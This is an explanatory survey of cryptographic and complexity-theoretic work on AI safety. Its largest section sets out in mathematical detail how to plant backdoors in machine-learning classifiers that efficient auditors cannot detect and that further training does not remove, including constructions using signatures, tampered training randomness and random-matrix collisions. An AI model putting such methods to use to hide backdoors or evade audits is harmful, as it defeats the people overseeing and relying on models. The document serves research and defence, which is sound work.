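# Cryptographers and complexity theorists working on AI safety

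## The researchers, their methods and the terms they use

Cryptography is the branch of computer science concerned with communicating and computing securely when someone is trying to interfere. Computational complexity theory studies how much time, memory or communication solving a problem takes. Many people work in both fields, because almost every modern encryption method depends on some problem being too hard to solve in practice. Since about 2018, and in larger numbers since 2022, researchers from these fields have also worked on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm through accidents, misuse or goals their developers never intended.

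Shafi Goldwasser, who received the Turing Award in 2012, and Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT study backdoors, hidden mechanisms that let the holder of a secret key change a model's output on inputs of their choice. Yael Kalai, also at MIT, looks for ways to check an AI system's answer without redoing its work. Scott Aaronson, who discussed his move from quantum complexity theory in an interview with Filan (2023), designed a watermark, a statistical signal in generated text that a detector with the right key can find. Boaz Barak has examined whether any watermark can withstand a determined attempt to remove it. Paul Christiano helped to propose debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, and later asked what people can learn about a neural network's behaviour from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *On Trust*, a talk to an OpenAI audience, Goldwasser (2024) described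 the community as "not very large".

Part of the motive is unease about the existing evidence. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson writes that progress in alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, has been almost entirely empirical. Researchers try things, see what works and publish bar charts. Those uneasy about this fear that methods supported only by experiments will fail on systems far more capable than the ones tested.

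### From adversary to proof

Goldwasser sees cryptography as a set of tools for trusting technology even when adversaries are present. The adversary is part of the problem's definition, because without eavesdroppers people could send messages unencrypted, and without impersonators websites would not need to prove their identity. She proposes applying this approach to machine learning, which she had already described as cryptography's "next frontier" in her 2018 lecture *Cryptography & Machine Learning*.

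Once cryptographers have chosen a task, they specify the adversary, define what it means for the adversary to win, build a scheme, and prove that any winning adversary could be used to solve a problem believed to be hard. With digital signatures, for example, the task is to let a person attach to a document a string that anyone can check but only that person can produce. The signer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key for checking.

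Cryptographers assume that the adversary, here a forger, knows the public key and every detail of the method, and can get the signer to sign documents the forger chooses. They assume nothing about the forger's strategy and limit only the forger's running time.

A forger wins by producing a valid signature on even one document that the signer never signed, however useless the document. The scheme is secure if every forger with a realistic amount of computing time has a negligible chance of winning, meaning a chance that shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the key length.

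To build a scheme one needs a source of hardness, and the simplest is a one-way function: a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Multiplication is the usual illustration. Any computer can quickly multiply two numbers, while splitting a large enough product back into its prime factors could take centuries, as Quanta Magazine's *Cryptography’s Future Will Be Quantum-Safe. Here’s How It Will Work* (2022) explains. Leslie Lamport showed in 1979 how to turn any one-way function $f$ into a signature that works once. For each of the $n$ bits of the document, the signer picks two random strings, one to stand for 0 and one for 1, and publishes the value of $f$ on all $2n$ strings. To sign, the signer reveals the string that matches each bit. Anyone can apply $f$ to the revealed strings and compare the results with the published values. (Later schemes combine many such keys so that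 one person can sign any number of documents.)

The last step is a reduction, a proof that turns anyone who breaks the scheme into a solver of the hard problem. Suppose that a forger succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$ after seeing one signature. Someone who wants to reverse $f$ on a given value $y$ can then use the forger as a tool:

1. Prepare a public key in the normal way, but put $y$ in one of the $2n$ slots, chosen at random.
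2. Sign the one document that the forger asks for. With probability 1/2 this does not require the missing string behind $y$.
3. Wait for the forgery. The forged document differs from the signed one in at least one bit, and with probability at least $1/n$ the slot holding $y$ is at such a position. The forgery then contains a string that $f$ maps to $y$.

The procedure reverses $f$ with probability at least $\varepsilon/2n$. If $f$ is one-way, that probability must be negligible, and so must $\varepsilon$. The proof doesn't assume any particular forgery technique, so it covers strategies that nobody has thought of yet, which is why it appeals to people worried about future AI systems. But it covers only attacks within the game as defined, so it doesn't rule out a thief copying the secret key from the signer's laptop.

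Goldwasser stresses that the assumption must be independent of the scheme, since otherwise one could simply assume the scheme is secure. If the assumption is independent, a successful attack at least solves a problem that people could not solve before. The same steps can also show that no secure solution exists, as several of the results on AI do.

### Assumptions in place of proofs of hardness

In this literature, a computation is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size $n$. For $n = 1000$, a procedure with $n^2$ steps takes a million steps, while the number of steps in one with $2^n$ steps has more than 300 digits. A method that needs $n^5$ steps counts as efficient but may still be too slow to be useful in practice, and a guarantee about what happens as $n$ grows does not by itself establish whether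 a system of a particular size is safe.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also establish P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. That conjecture remains open, and Aaronson (2026) noted in *The Mathocalypse* that even the hundreds of mathematical results OpenAI released in October 2026 did not include a proof of it. Cryptographers therefore work from hardness assumptions, which are unproved but long-tested beliefs that no efficient algorithm solves a given problem. A theorem that depends on such an assumption is called a conditional result.

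The evidence for these beliefs is mostly a record of failed attacks. Vaikuntanathan told NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that people with the best AI models should try to break cryptography, because only such attempts would increase his and his colleagues' trust in it. Long-held beliefs can also turn out to be false. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about the logic problem 3-SAT that hundreds of papers rely on. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported that outside specialists had yet to validate the proof, and even if it holds, the new algorithm does not run in polynomial time and leaves open whether P ≠ NP.

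The assumption that matters most for the work on AI is learning with errors, or LWE. Take a secret pair of numbers, $s_1 = 3$ and $s_2 = 5$, and do all arithmetic modulo 17, so that only the remainder after division by 17 counts. Then $4s_1 + 7s_2 = 47$, which leaves 13. Given enough exact equations like this one, anyone can recover the secret by eliminating one unknown at a time, as in school algebra. In LWE each published result is slightly wrong, say 14 in place of 13. In general the solver sees random coefficients $a_i$ together with

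$$b_i = \langle a_i, s\rangle + e_i \pmod q,$$

where $\langle a_i, s\rangle$ is the sum of the coefficients times the secret numbers and $e_i$ is a small random error. Elimination now combines the errors as well, and with hundreds of unknowns they soon drown the signal.

Learning with errors (LWE) is closely related to lattices, which are regular arrangements of points in many dimensions. New lattice points are easy to generate by adding known ones, but a point close to the origin is hard to find when the known ones are far from it. Goldwasser points out that random instances of LWE are as hard as the worst instances of certain lattice problems, so a designer can pick an instance at random without worrying that it is easy. She also cites as an advantage that the best known algorithm for LWE takes exponential time, even on a quantum computer.

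It is still fair to describe plain LWE as "believed hard", but in late November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by its Claude models, for Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, which are variants with extra algebraic structure. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* names both among the problems affected. The attack is wholly impractical at the sizes in use. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that three companion papers raised the company's confidence in unstructured lattices, the family to which plain LWE belongs.

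### Two kinds of undetectability

A pseudorandom function is a function with a secret key whose outputs look random to every efficient observer without the key. Cryptographers again define this with a game, in which the observer sends inputs of its choice to a box that contains either the keyed function or a truly random one, then guesses which it contains. The function is pseudorandom if no efficient observer guesses correctly noticeably more than half the time. Aaronson's watermark uses such a function to replace some of the random choices a language model makes when it picks words.

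Pseudorandom functions also explain an old connection between cryptography and machine learning. An efficient learner that could predict such a function from examples could also distinguish it from a random function. No efficient algorithm can do this for a good pseudorandom function, so every efficient learner must fail to predict one. Goldwasser (2019), in *Safe Machine Learning*, described a history in which success in one field often produced an impossible task for the other.

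An observer with unlimited time could win the game by trying every key and comparing the predictions with the answers received. Undetectability can therefore be computational or statistical. An altered object is computationally undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from an unaltered one noticeably better than guessing. It is statistically undetectable if the altered and unaltered objects have nearly the same probability distribution, so that even unlimited computing power barely helps. The usual measure is the total variation distance $d$, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. An auditor who receives a single object, altered or unaltered with equal odds, can guess correctly with probability at most $1/2 + d/2$, even with unlimited computing power. Statistical undetectability needs no hardness assumption.

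In Goldwasser's version for backdoors, an auditing firm receives an honest model and a backdoored one in random order and has to say which is which. The difficulty depends on whether the testers have black-box access, which lets them only choose inputs and look at outputs, or white-box access, which also lets them read the weights. For example, a trainer could add to a network a small component that looks for a valid digital signature hidden in the input and changes the output when it finds one. Black-box testers cannot forge a signature, so they will practically never trigger the component, but white-box testers might notice it when they read the network.

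Obfuscation is meant to hide the component from such a reader. It rewrites a program so that it still runs but its code reveals nothing useful about how it works. The most natural definition would require the code to reveal no more than black-box access does. Barak and six co-authors proved in 2001 that no method can achieve this for all programs. Cryptographers have since worked with a weaker requirement, that the obfuscated versions of two equally long programs with identical behaviour be computationally indistinguishable. The same issue arises in research on explaining neural networks, where the goal is to uncover how a program works rather than hide it. Aaronson asks what a person can learn from the weights in polynomial time beyond what queries would show, and expects that in the worst case some of a network's behaviour could stay hidden.

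### Provers and verifiers

In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a claim is true. For example, a prover might claim that two otherwise identical balls are red and green, to a verifier who cannot see colour. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they changed places. If the colours differ, the prover always answers correctly. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and the chance of twenty correct guesses in a row is below one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore convince the verifier that the colours differ, even though the verifier cannot see them.

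A proof system must let an honest prover succeed and must catch a false claim with high probability. The second requirement is called soundness and, like undetectability, has two strengths. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) calls soundness statistical if it holds against provers with unlimited computing power and computational if it holds against efficient ones. For AI, the prover would be a model and the verifier a person or a simpler program. The prover would then also have to be efficient, and the verifier much faster still. Researchers call such a proof system doubly efficient.

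### Why failure needs a definition

The argument for applying these tools to AI depends more on how cryptographers work than on any one technique. In *Cryptography and AI*, slides from 2025, Vaikuntanathan argues that cryptographers have a role in trustworthy AI because they write definitions, think like an adversary, prove things by reduction and turn hard problems into useful systems. He asks what access an adversary has, what her goals are and how her success is measured. In the abstract of a July 2026 seminar, he adds that cryptography precisely defined vague ideas such as privacy and knowledge, and found ways for a party with little computing power to reach its goals despite a much stronger opponent (Vaikuntanathan, 2026). People who supervise highly capable AI systems may be in that weaker position.

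He does not claim the transfer is easy. He describes cryptography as "theory first", adversarial and maximalistic, and machine learning as empirical, optimistic and pragmatic. Cryptography's existing hard problems may also not be enough. When he and his colleagues tried to build compact numerical summaries of data that resist deliberate manipulation, the field's standard assumptions, including those based on lattices, did not suffice, and they had to introduce a new one. A theorem under a new assumption gives less assurance than one under LWE until people have spent some years trying to break the assumption.

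Backdoors fit the method well because all three of his questions have answers. The attacker holds a secret key and wants to be able to take any input $x$ and any desired output $y$ and find an input close to $x$ on which the model returns $y$. Success also requires that auditors cannot tell the backdoored model from one without a backdoor, and that people without the key cannot find such inputs. Researchers can prove or refute each of these claims.

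Only part of the watermarking problem is precisely defined. Whether a detector finds a signal in unaltered text is a precise question, but a student can request an essay in French and then use a translation program, which destroys the signal in Aaronson's scheme. Aaronson would like to mark the underlying ideas, but says he does not know how to formalise what that means.

The method can't yet be applied to alignment as a whole because it needs a definition to start from. Vaikuntanathan goes through a series of attacks on the filters that AI companies place around their models and observes that there is still no definition of alignment. Aaronson sees the same obstacle to using the great theorems on interactive proofs, which all require a mathematical statement to verify. Nobody knows how to write "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" as such a statement, and he suspects that doing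 so is most of the problem. After several years in the area, he reports that he has a collection of problems where theory helps or plausibly could, but no systematic answer.

Yael Kalai spent years on proofs for cloud computing, where a customer rents someone else's machines and wants to know that they ran the right program. That customer knows which computation to request. With AI, she told Woods (2025) in *The Expanding Frontier of Modern Cryptography with MIT CSAIL Professor Yael Kalai*, "I just want an answer." Even checking an answer is then difficult, because the user hasn't specified a computation to check.

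Researchers have proposed two partial ways around this difficulty. Goldwasser argues that proving every step of a model's training correct asks too much, and that it may be easier to prove the properties people care about, such as accuracy or robustness. Each property still needs its own definition. Chen and colleagues instead leave human judgement undefined and treat it as an oracle, which answers questions but whose inner workings nobody can inspect. The aim is for the verifier to reach a reliable verdict while asking the human very few questions. This makes the problem mathematical again, but only by taking the human's answers as the standard of correctness.

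## Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir (then at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton) gave the first precise definitions of the backdoor problem in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They begin with a bank that pays an outside company, which they call Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The classifier uses a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount to decide whether to approve the loan.

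The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy by setting aside some applications whose correct answers it knows, running the classifier on them and counting the mistakes. But this reveals little about inputs that rarely occur. Snoogle could build in a mechanism that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount. It could then sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service.

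Machine learning researchers had been planting such backdoors for years, often by adding doctored examples to the training data, and trying to detect them. When they called a backdoor undetectable, they usually meant that existing detectors missed it, and better detectors tended to follow. Vaikuntanathan told Quanta Magazine, in *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, that this reminded him of cryptography in the 1950s and 1960s, when people built systems that worked but had no theory of why they were secure.

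### What the definition requires

The definition starts from an honest training algorithm, Train, which takes labelled examples and returns a classifier $h$ that answers $+1$ or $-1$. A backdoor for Train consists of two efficient algorithms. The first, Backdoor, takes the place of Train and returns a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a secret backdoor key $bk$. The second, Activate, uses the key to turn any input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ that gets the opposite answer:

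$$x' = \text{Activate}(x; bk), \qquad \|x - x'\| \le \gamma, \qquad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the largest change allowed. Depending on the construction, it limits either the number of coordinates that change or the Euclidean distance between the two inputs. When a model returns a number between $-1$ and $1$ instead of a yes or no, the key holder chooses whether to push it towards $-1$ or $1$.

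The backdoor is undetectable if, for every distribution of training data and every efficient tester $A$, the difference

$$\left|\Pr[A(h) = 1] - \Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1]\right|$$

is negligible. The black-box and white-box versions of this requirement correspond to two kinds of customer. A company with no machine learning staff will probably just try out the finished model, while one that merely lacks computing power can specify the network and the training procedure and then inspect the result.

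The definition compares $\tilde h$ with what Train would have produced. A backdoored model must be about as accurate as an honest one, since otherwise the bank could tell them apart by measuring accuracy. Inputs that set off the backdoor must therefore be extremely rare in ordinary data. But undetectability does not guarantee that the key gives its holder an advantage. If anyone can easily fool the classifiers that Train produces, a backdoored classifier can be just as easy to fool without the key and still satisfy the definition.

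### A signature check beside the classifier

The simplest backdoor uses a kind of password. Goldwasser and colleagues split the input's coordinates into $n$ groups and choose a secret bit for each. The backdoor activates if every bit correctly records whether its group has an odd or even number of non-negative entries. For any given input, this happens with probability $2^{-n}$ over the choice of the bits, so testers will practically never see it. Someone who knows the bits can activate the backdoor on any input by flipping the sign of at most one entry per group. But the bits are written into the network. Anyone who reads them there, or works them out from enough backdoored inputs, can use the backdoor too.

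A digital signature solves this problem because the key for checking signatures is useless for making them. The attacker treats each input as three parts: the main content $w$, a single bit $y$, and a space $\sigma$ large enough to hold a signature. The attacker then adds a signature check to an existing classifier $h$:

$$\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w, y),\\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

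The backdoor key is the secret signing key. To get a particular answer, the holder sets $y$ accordingly, signs $(w, y)$ and writes the signature into $\sigma$. If signatures are $n$ bits long, at most $n + 1$ bits of the input change. The attacker doesn't need the training data, and the method works with any training procedure. The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, which is all that signatures require.

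The proof is a short reduction. The two models can differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. If an efficient tester could find such a difference, a forger who knows only the public checking key could build $\tilde h$, run the tester on it and copy a valid signature from the input the tester found. No efficient forger can succeed with more than negligible probability, so neither can the tester.

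This argument still works if the tester reads the weights, because they contain only the public key. Even an expert who recognises the signature check cannot produce an input on which the backdoor changes the answer.

Suppose a random guess at a signature is valid with probability $2^{-128}$, a common level of security. A bank testing a million random inputs per second would need almost two weeks to try $2^{40}$ of them, about a trillion. Its chance of hitting a valid signature would be at most about $2^{40} \times 2^{-128} = 2^{-88}$, or roughly 3 in $10^{27}$. The theorem also covers more sophisticated searches than random guessing, as long as they are efficient.

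The input needs room for the signature. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 brightness values, so an attacker could hide a 512-bit signature in the lowest bits of a few hundred of them without visibly changing the photograph. A loan application contains much less data. If the bank stores the requested amount as a 32-bit number, that field is too small to hold the signature, and Snoogle would have to use other fields as well.

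### What customers can learn from examples

Snoogle's customers would see backdoored applications, and one of them might try to use these to work out how the backdoor works and set up a rival service. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if such examples don't help. Their definition compares an attacker who has only the model with one who can also request backdoored versions of as many inputs as time allows. Both try to find an adversarial example, which is an input changed slightly so that the model's answer flips. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient attacker who can request backdoored inputs, there is an efficient attacker with only the model who succeeds almost as often.

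The definition has to be a comparison because most classifiers have adversarial examples anyway, and an attacker may find some without help. It also excludes pairs in which the altered input is one the attacker was given. Otherwise, an attacker who had received a backdoored input $\tilde x_1$ could pair it with another nearby input and present the pair as a new discovery.

The signature backdoor meets this definition because an attacker who produces a new backdoored input must also produce a new message-signature pair, which is a forgery. This requires a signature scheme slightly stronger than usual, one that also prevents attackers from making a second signature for a message the key holder has already signed. Otherwise a customer could turn one purchased application into another that counts as new.

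The remaining attackers use the examples to find ordinary adversarial examples. An attacker without examples can generate a new pair of keys, put the new checking key into the model and produce its own examples. It can then find any ordinary weakness that an attacker with real examples could find.

Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the model. Kim told Quanta Magazine that it could be a piece of Python code attached to the network. If the code were obfuscated, a tester could still detect the tampering, because an honestly trained network doesn't look like an obfuscated program. Zamir pointed out that unintelligible code would at least give a malicious trainer plausible deniability. Goldwasser and colleagues write that the guarantees of the weaker, achievable form of obfuscation are not enough for white-box undetectability. They leave open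 whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

### Why further training may not remove it

A cautious bank might try to disrupt any backdoor by training the model further on its own data. The standard method is gradient descent, which repeatedly estimates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error and then adjusts the weights to reduce it. This does not remove most natural versions of the signature backdoor, because the signature check returns "no" on every input the bank can produce. Small changes to the weights inside the check then have no effect on the error, so gradient descent does not change them.

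Goldwasser and colleagues call a network persistent if its gradient is zero, so that gradient descent never changes it. They also prove the more general result that any network $N$ can be converted into a network $N'$ that gives the same answer on every input and is persistent whatever measure of error the bank chooses. $N'$ contains three copies of $N$ and a layer that takes their majority vote. Changing a single weight inside a copy can affect only that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. Small changes to a weight in the voting layer don't affect the result either. Since the gradient measures the effect of changing one weight at a time, it is zero everywhere.

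The proof requires copies that vote yes or no, because a small change to one weight could shift an average of graded outputs. It also doesn't cover methods that change many weights at once, which could alter two copies together. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the new network looks normal, and a bank that continued training and saw that no weight had changed would have good reason to be suspicious.

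### Tampering only with the random numbers

A bank with its own experts could choose the type of network, supply the data, specify the training code and read every weight afterwards. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for certain networks, Snoogle can comply with all of this and still plant a backdoor by tampering with the random numbers used in training.

Their main example is a method called random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The network has one hidden layer between its input and its output. Each hidden unit $i$ draws a random vector $g_i$, whose $d$ entries follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, and a random number $b_i$ between 0 and 1. It then computes

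$$\phi_i(x) = \cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\bigr).$$

These random values never change. Training only sets a weight $w_i$ for each unit, and the classifier outputs the sign of $\sum_i w_i \phi_i(x)$.

To plant the backdoor, Snoogle picks a secret vector $bk$ and draws the vectors $g_i$ from a different distribution, so that every $\langle g_i, bk\rangle$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $bk$ to an input shifts the angle in each cosine by a whole number of turns plus half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, if $\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i = 0.1$, the unit's value is $\cos(36°) \approx 0.81$. If $\langle g_i, bk\rangle = 2.5$, adding $bk$ raises the 0.1 to 2.6 and changes the value to $\cos(216°) \approx -0.81$. Every unit changes sign, so their weighted sum does too, whatever weights training produced.

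In practice the inner products are only close to half-integers, which leaves a small error in each unit. The authors therefore assume that the weighted sum is never extremely close to zero, so these errors cannot change the final answer.

The bank would have to notice that the vectors $g_i$ do not come from a true Gaussian distribution. Seen from almost any direction, they form the usual round cloud. Only along the secret direction do they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, which is why researchers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Finding the layers is closely related to a problem called continuous learning with errors, or CLWE. Instead of the whole numbers of ordinary LWE, the solver sees Gaussian vectors $y$, each with a number

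$$z = \gamma\langle y, s\rangle + e \pmod 1,$$

where $s$ is a secret direction, $e$ is a small random error and $\gamma$ now sets how closely the layers are spaced. The task is to tell these numbers from uniformly random ones. Keeping only the vectors whose $z$ is close to 1/2 gives the pancakes that the backdoor needs.

Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, proved that an efficient algorithm for CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for worst-case lattice problems. The backdoor theorem therefore assumes that these problems are hard even for quantum computers. Bruna and colleagues point out that their result could also offer a new route for quantum attacks on lattices. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (2022) later added a reduction from ordinary LWE. Together, these results give better evidence that CLWE is hard than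 one would expect for such a young problem. *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024) mentions new public-key encryption schemes among CLWE's other uses.

Given this assumption, the proof of undetectability is simple. If an efficient tester could tell the backdoored network from an honest one, someone with a set of vectors, either all Gaussian or all pancakes, could use them as the $g_i$, run the rest of the honest training and give the tester the result. The tester's verdict would reveal which kind of vectors they were, which, by assumption, no efficient algorithm can do. The same argument applies to existing detectors. For instance, spectral methods look for directions in which the data vary unusually, and a spectral method that caught this backdoor would also break lattice-based cryptography.

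The change to the input can be small. With a million input coordinates, the theorem allows a secret vector that changes only 100 of them and has length 20. By comparison, the theory of naturally occurring adversarial examples predicts a distance of around $\sqrt{d}$, or 1,000. However, with the smaller vector, the proof relies on CLWE in only 100 dimensions, while lattice cryptographers usually work with several hundred or more. At any fixed input size, making the change less noticeable weakens the guarantee that the backdoor is hidden.

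This backdoor is also easy to replicate. Activate adds the same vector to every input, so a customer can obtain the key by subtracting the original application from the cleaned one, and a single sale could ruin Snoogle's business.

More worryingly for the bank, the model could contain the backdoor even if Snoogle supplied a cryptographic proof that it ran exactly the agreed code on exactly the agreed data. To rule that out, the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training. Cryptographers already had reason to worry about random number generators, because Dual_EC_DRBG, which the US standards body NIST had approved, turned out to have a backdoor.

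### A second example with ReLU units

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. It also has one hidden layer with random vectors $g_i$, and the classifier outputs "yes" if the average output of the units exceeds a threshold. The attacker draws the vectors from a distribution that is slightly more spread out in one secret direction, which involves only a few coordinates. Adding a multiple of this direction to an input makes the values entering the units more spread out. Because the units replace negative values with zero, their average output rises and crosses the threshold. This backdoor can only change a "no" to a "yes".

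Detecting such a direction is called sparse PCA, and its hardness follows from the planted clique conjecture. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair among 10,000 people know each other, and then someone may or may not choose 50 of them and make them all mutual acquaintances. The conjecture is that, as the numbers grow, no efficient algorithm can tell whether such a group has been added if the group is much smaller than the square root of the population. Unlike the lattice assumption, this conjecture is directly about random instances and does not rest on the hardness of a worst-case problem.

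In the 2022 FOCS version of the paper, Goldwasser and colleagues describe the ReLU construction as preliminary. It is mainly useful as evidence that such backdoors don't depend on the cosines used in the first example. Both constructions use a distribution that no efficient test can distinguish from the honest one, but that contains a secret that controls the units.

### The consequence for certifying robustness

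A classifier is robust if it has no adversarial examples within some distance. Many researchers have tried to train robust classifiers and to certify that a given classifier is robust. The bank would like such a certificate because it would guarantee that no small change to an application flips the decision.

Suppose that a training algorithm always returned perfectly robust classifiers and had an undetectable backdoor. The Backdoor algorithm would then return a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, yet no efficient tester could tell it from a robust one. The FOCS version concludes that no efficient certifier could approve every robust classifier and reject every other one, because that certifier could tell the two apart.

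How much this rules out depends on what the certifier can see. If it can only query the model, the signature construction provides the necessary backdoor for every training algorithm, including future ones. If it can read the weights, the argument needs a training algorithm that produces robust models and also has a white-box undetectable backdoor. The 2022 paper has white-box backdoors only for its two kinds of random-feature network. The paper acknowledges that these networks are not immune to ordinary adversarial examples, but cites work by De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd suggesting that random hidden layers offer some resistance. The impossibility result for certifiers that read the weights therefore still depends on a training algorithm with both properties, which nobody has yet exhibited.

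The argument also might not rule out a certifier that never approves a non-robust classifier but sometimes rejects a robust one. It shows only that such a certifier must reject nearly every classifier from a training algorithm with an undetectable backdoor. The certifier could still approve classifiers from an algorithm without one.

"Perfectly robust" must also be defined relative to a distance. In $d$ dimensions, a random input very probably lies within about $\sqrt{d}$ of any nontrivial classifier's boundary between the two answers, so no useful classifier can be robust at that distance. The backdoors work at much shorter distances, where robustness is still possible, so they take away robustness that an honest trainer might have provided.

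The same mathematics can also protect a model from attackers. If an otherwise robust model contains the signature backdoor, every input has an adversarial example, but nobody without the key can find one. Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had used signatures in a similar way in 2020 to build classifiers whose adversarial examples no efficient attacker can find. Such a classifier is safe only if nobody holds the key.

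### How far the theorems reach

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Their theorems fully support this for testers who can only query a model. For testers who can read the weights, the theorems cover only two kinds of network with a single hidden layer, a result that Goldwasser and colleagues call a proof of concept. The definitions cover models that return a label or a single number, not systems that generate text. The Institute for Advanced Study's account, *Finding vulnerabilities in machine learning* (2022), also describes the work as "still theoretical", though it quotes Zamir as saying that using a network exactly as an outsider delivers it is "inherently dangerous".

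The restriction to one hidden layer matters because the white-box proofs depend on the first layer staying random. Modern networks have many layers, and training adjusts all of them, which could erase a pattern hidden in the starting values. The persistence theorem doesn't settle this, because it relies on a network made of three voting copies, which honest training would not produce. The paper names a natural next target, a backdoor that sits in the initial random weights, remains undetectable and survives gradient descent. Aleksander Mądry, a machine learning researcher at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that the cascade of effects from layer to layer makes such proofs far harder.

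The paper also doesn't measure how much the key adds to what an outsider could do without it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the CLWE construction, an efficient attacker without the key can outperform someone who has it.

Zamir suggests combining proof with experiment for deep networks. Researchers usually start from a backdoor that works in a large network and cannot prove that it is hidden. He would start from the simple cases where there is a proof, adapt those methods to deeper networks and test how well the resulting backdoors stay hidden. He thinks that looking at the first layer alone may give clues about how to tamper with the randomness.

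## How strong and how general the backdoor results are

Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn discovered that in the 2022 construction based on continuous learning with errors, people without the backdoor key can do just as well as those with it, so the key is of little use. Bogdanov and colleagues credit the two but don't describe the attack. Aaronson also names Neekon Vafa among those who have pointed out technical problems in the 2022 paper, and thinks further work is needed to clarify the situation.

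The flaw doesn't affect the proof of undetectability, but the proof now implies that honestly trained networks of this type are as easy to fool as backdoored ones. If the attack worked only on backdoored networks, a tester could use it to tell the two kinds apart, which the theorem rules out. A clever applicant could therefore fool the bank's classifier without paying Snoogle, even if no one had tampered with it.

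For the same reason, this construction cannot support the 2022 argument against certifying robustness from the weights, which requires the honestly trained network to be robust. The criticism does not apply to the signature construction, where the key's advantage depends on how robust the original classifier was.

### Inputs that collide

In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues published a backdoor with a provable advantage for the key holder. The key holder can change every coordinate of an input and leave the output almost unchanged, the reverse of Snoogle's backdoor, which flips the answer with a small change to the input. Two different inputs with nearly the same output are called a collision, and collisions could produce false matches in a system that compares images by the numerical summaries a network computes for them.

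The backdoor's strength is the ratio

$$\frac{\text{smallest } \|M(x') - M(x)\| \text{ that an efficient outsider can achieve}}{\text{largest } \|M(x + z) - M(x)\| \text{ that the key holder ever gets}},$$

where $M$ is the network and $z$ is the key, which its holder adds to any input $x$. The outsider may choose both inputs freely, while the key has to work on every input. A strength above one means that the key gives its holder a power that no efficient outsider has. When Bogdanov and colleagues apply the same idea to the 2022 construction, they get a strength below one.

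Their theorem covers networks of any depth that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by an $m \times n$ matrix $A$ of random Gaussian numbers, with $m$ much smaller than $n$, and training never changes it.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs consist of whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness values in a digital image.

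A random matrix of this kind compresses data while roughly preserving the distances between points, so engineers have reasons to use one. To plant the backdoor, the trainer picks a random vector $z$ of $+1$s and $-1$s, then draws each row of $A$ from the Gaussian distribution on the condition that its inner product with $z$ is almost zero. For example, if $z$ is $(1, 1, 1, -1)$, the row $(0.7, -1.2, 0.4, -0.1)$ has inner product zero with it. That row sends both the input $(3, 5, 2, 8)$ and the altered input $(4, 6, 3, 7)$ to $-3.9$. When every row meets the condition, $A(x + z)$ is nearly equal to $Ax$, and the later layers cannot make the small difference much larger.

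To find a collision, an outsider needs a vector of small whole numbers that balances all the rows at once. If fractions were allowed, school algebra would be enough, because a matrix with fewer rows than columns always sends some nonzero vector exactly to zero. With whole numbers, the problem is like dividing a pile of weights evenly between the two pans of a scale, except that the same division has to balance $m$ different piles. Earlier work showed that an efficient method for finding very good balances would also solve worst-case lattice problems. The restriction on the later layers matters here too, because if those layers could squash distant points together, an outsider might find collisions there without balancing anything.

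There are $2^n$ possible sign patterns, and each added row leaves fewer that balance every row well. A counting argument shows that a typical honest matrix has sign patterns that balance every row to within about $2^{-n/m}$, on a scale where an arbitrary pattern would give about 1. The best known efficient algorithm finds patterns that balance the rows only to within about $\sqrt{m/n}$. The backdoor's strength comes from the gap between these two bounds.

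Honestly trained networks therefore contain such collisions too, but only the dishonest trainer knows one. An auditor with unlimited time could try every sign pattern and find a vector that balances the matrix, but this would not show that the network has a backdoor, because an honestly generated matrix would also have such a vector.

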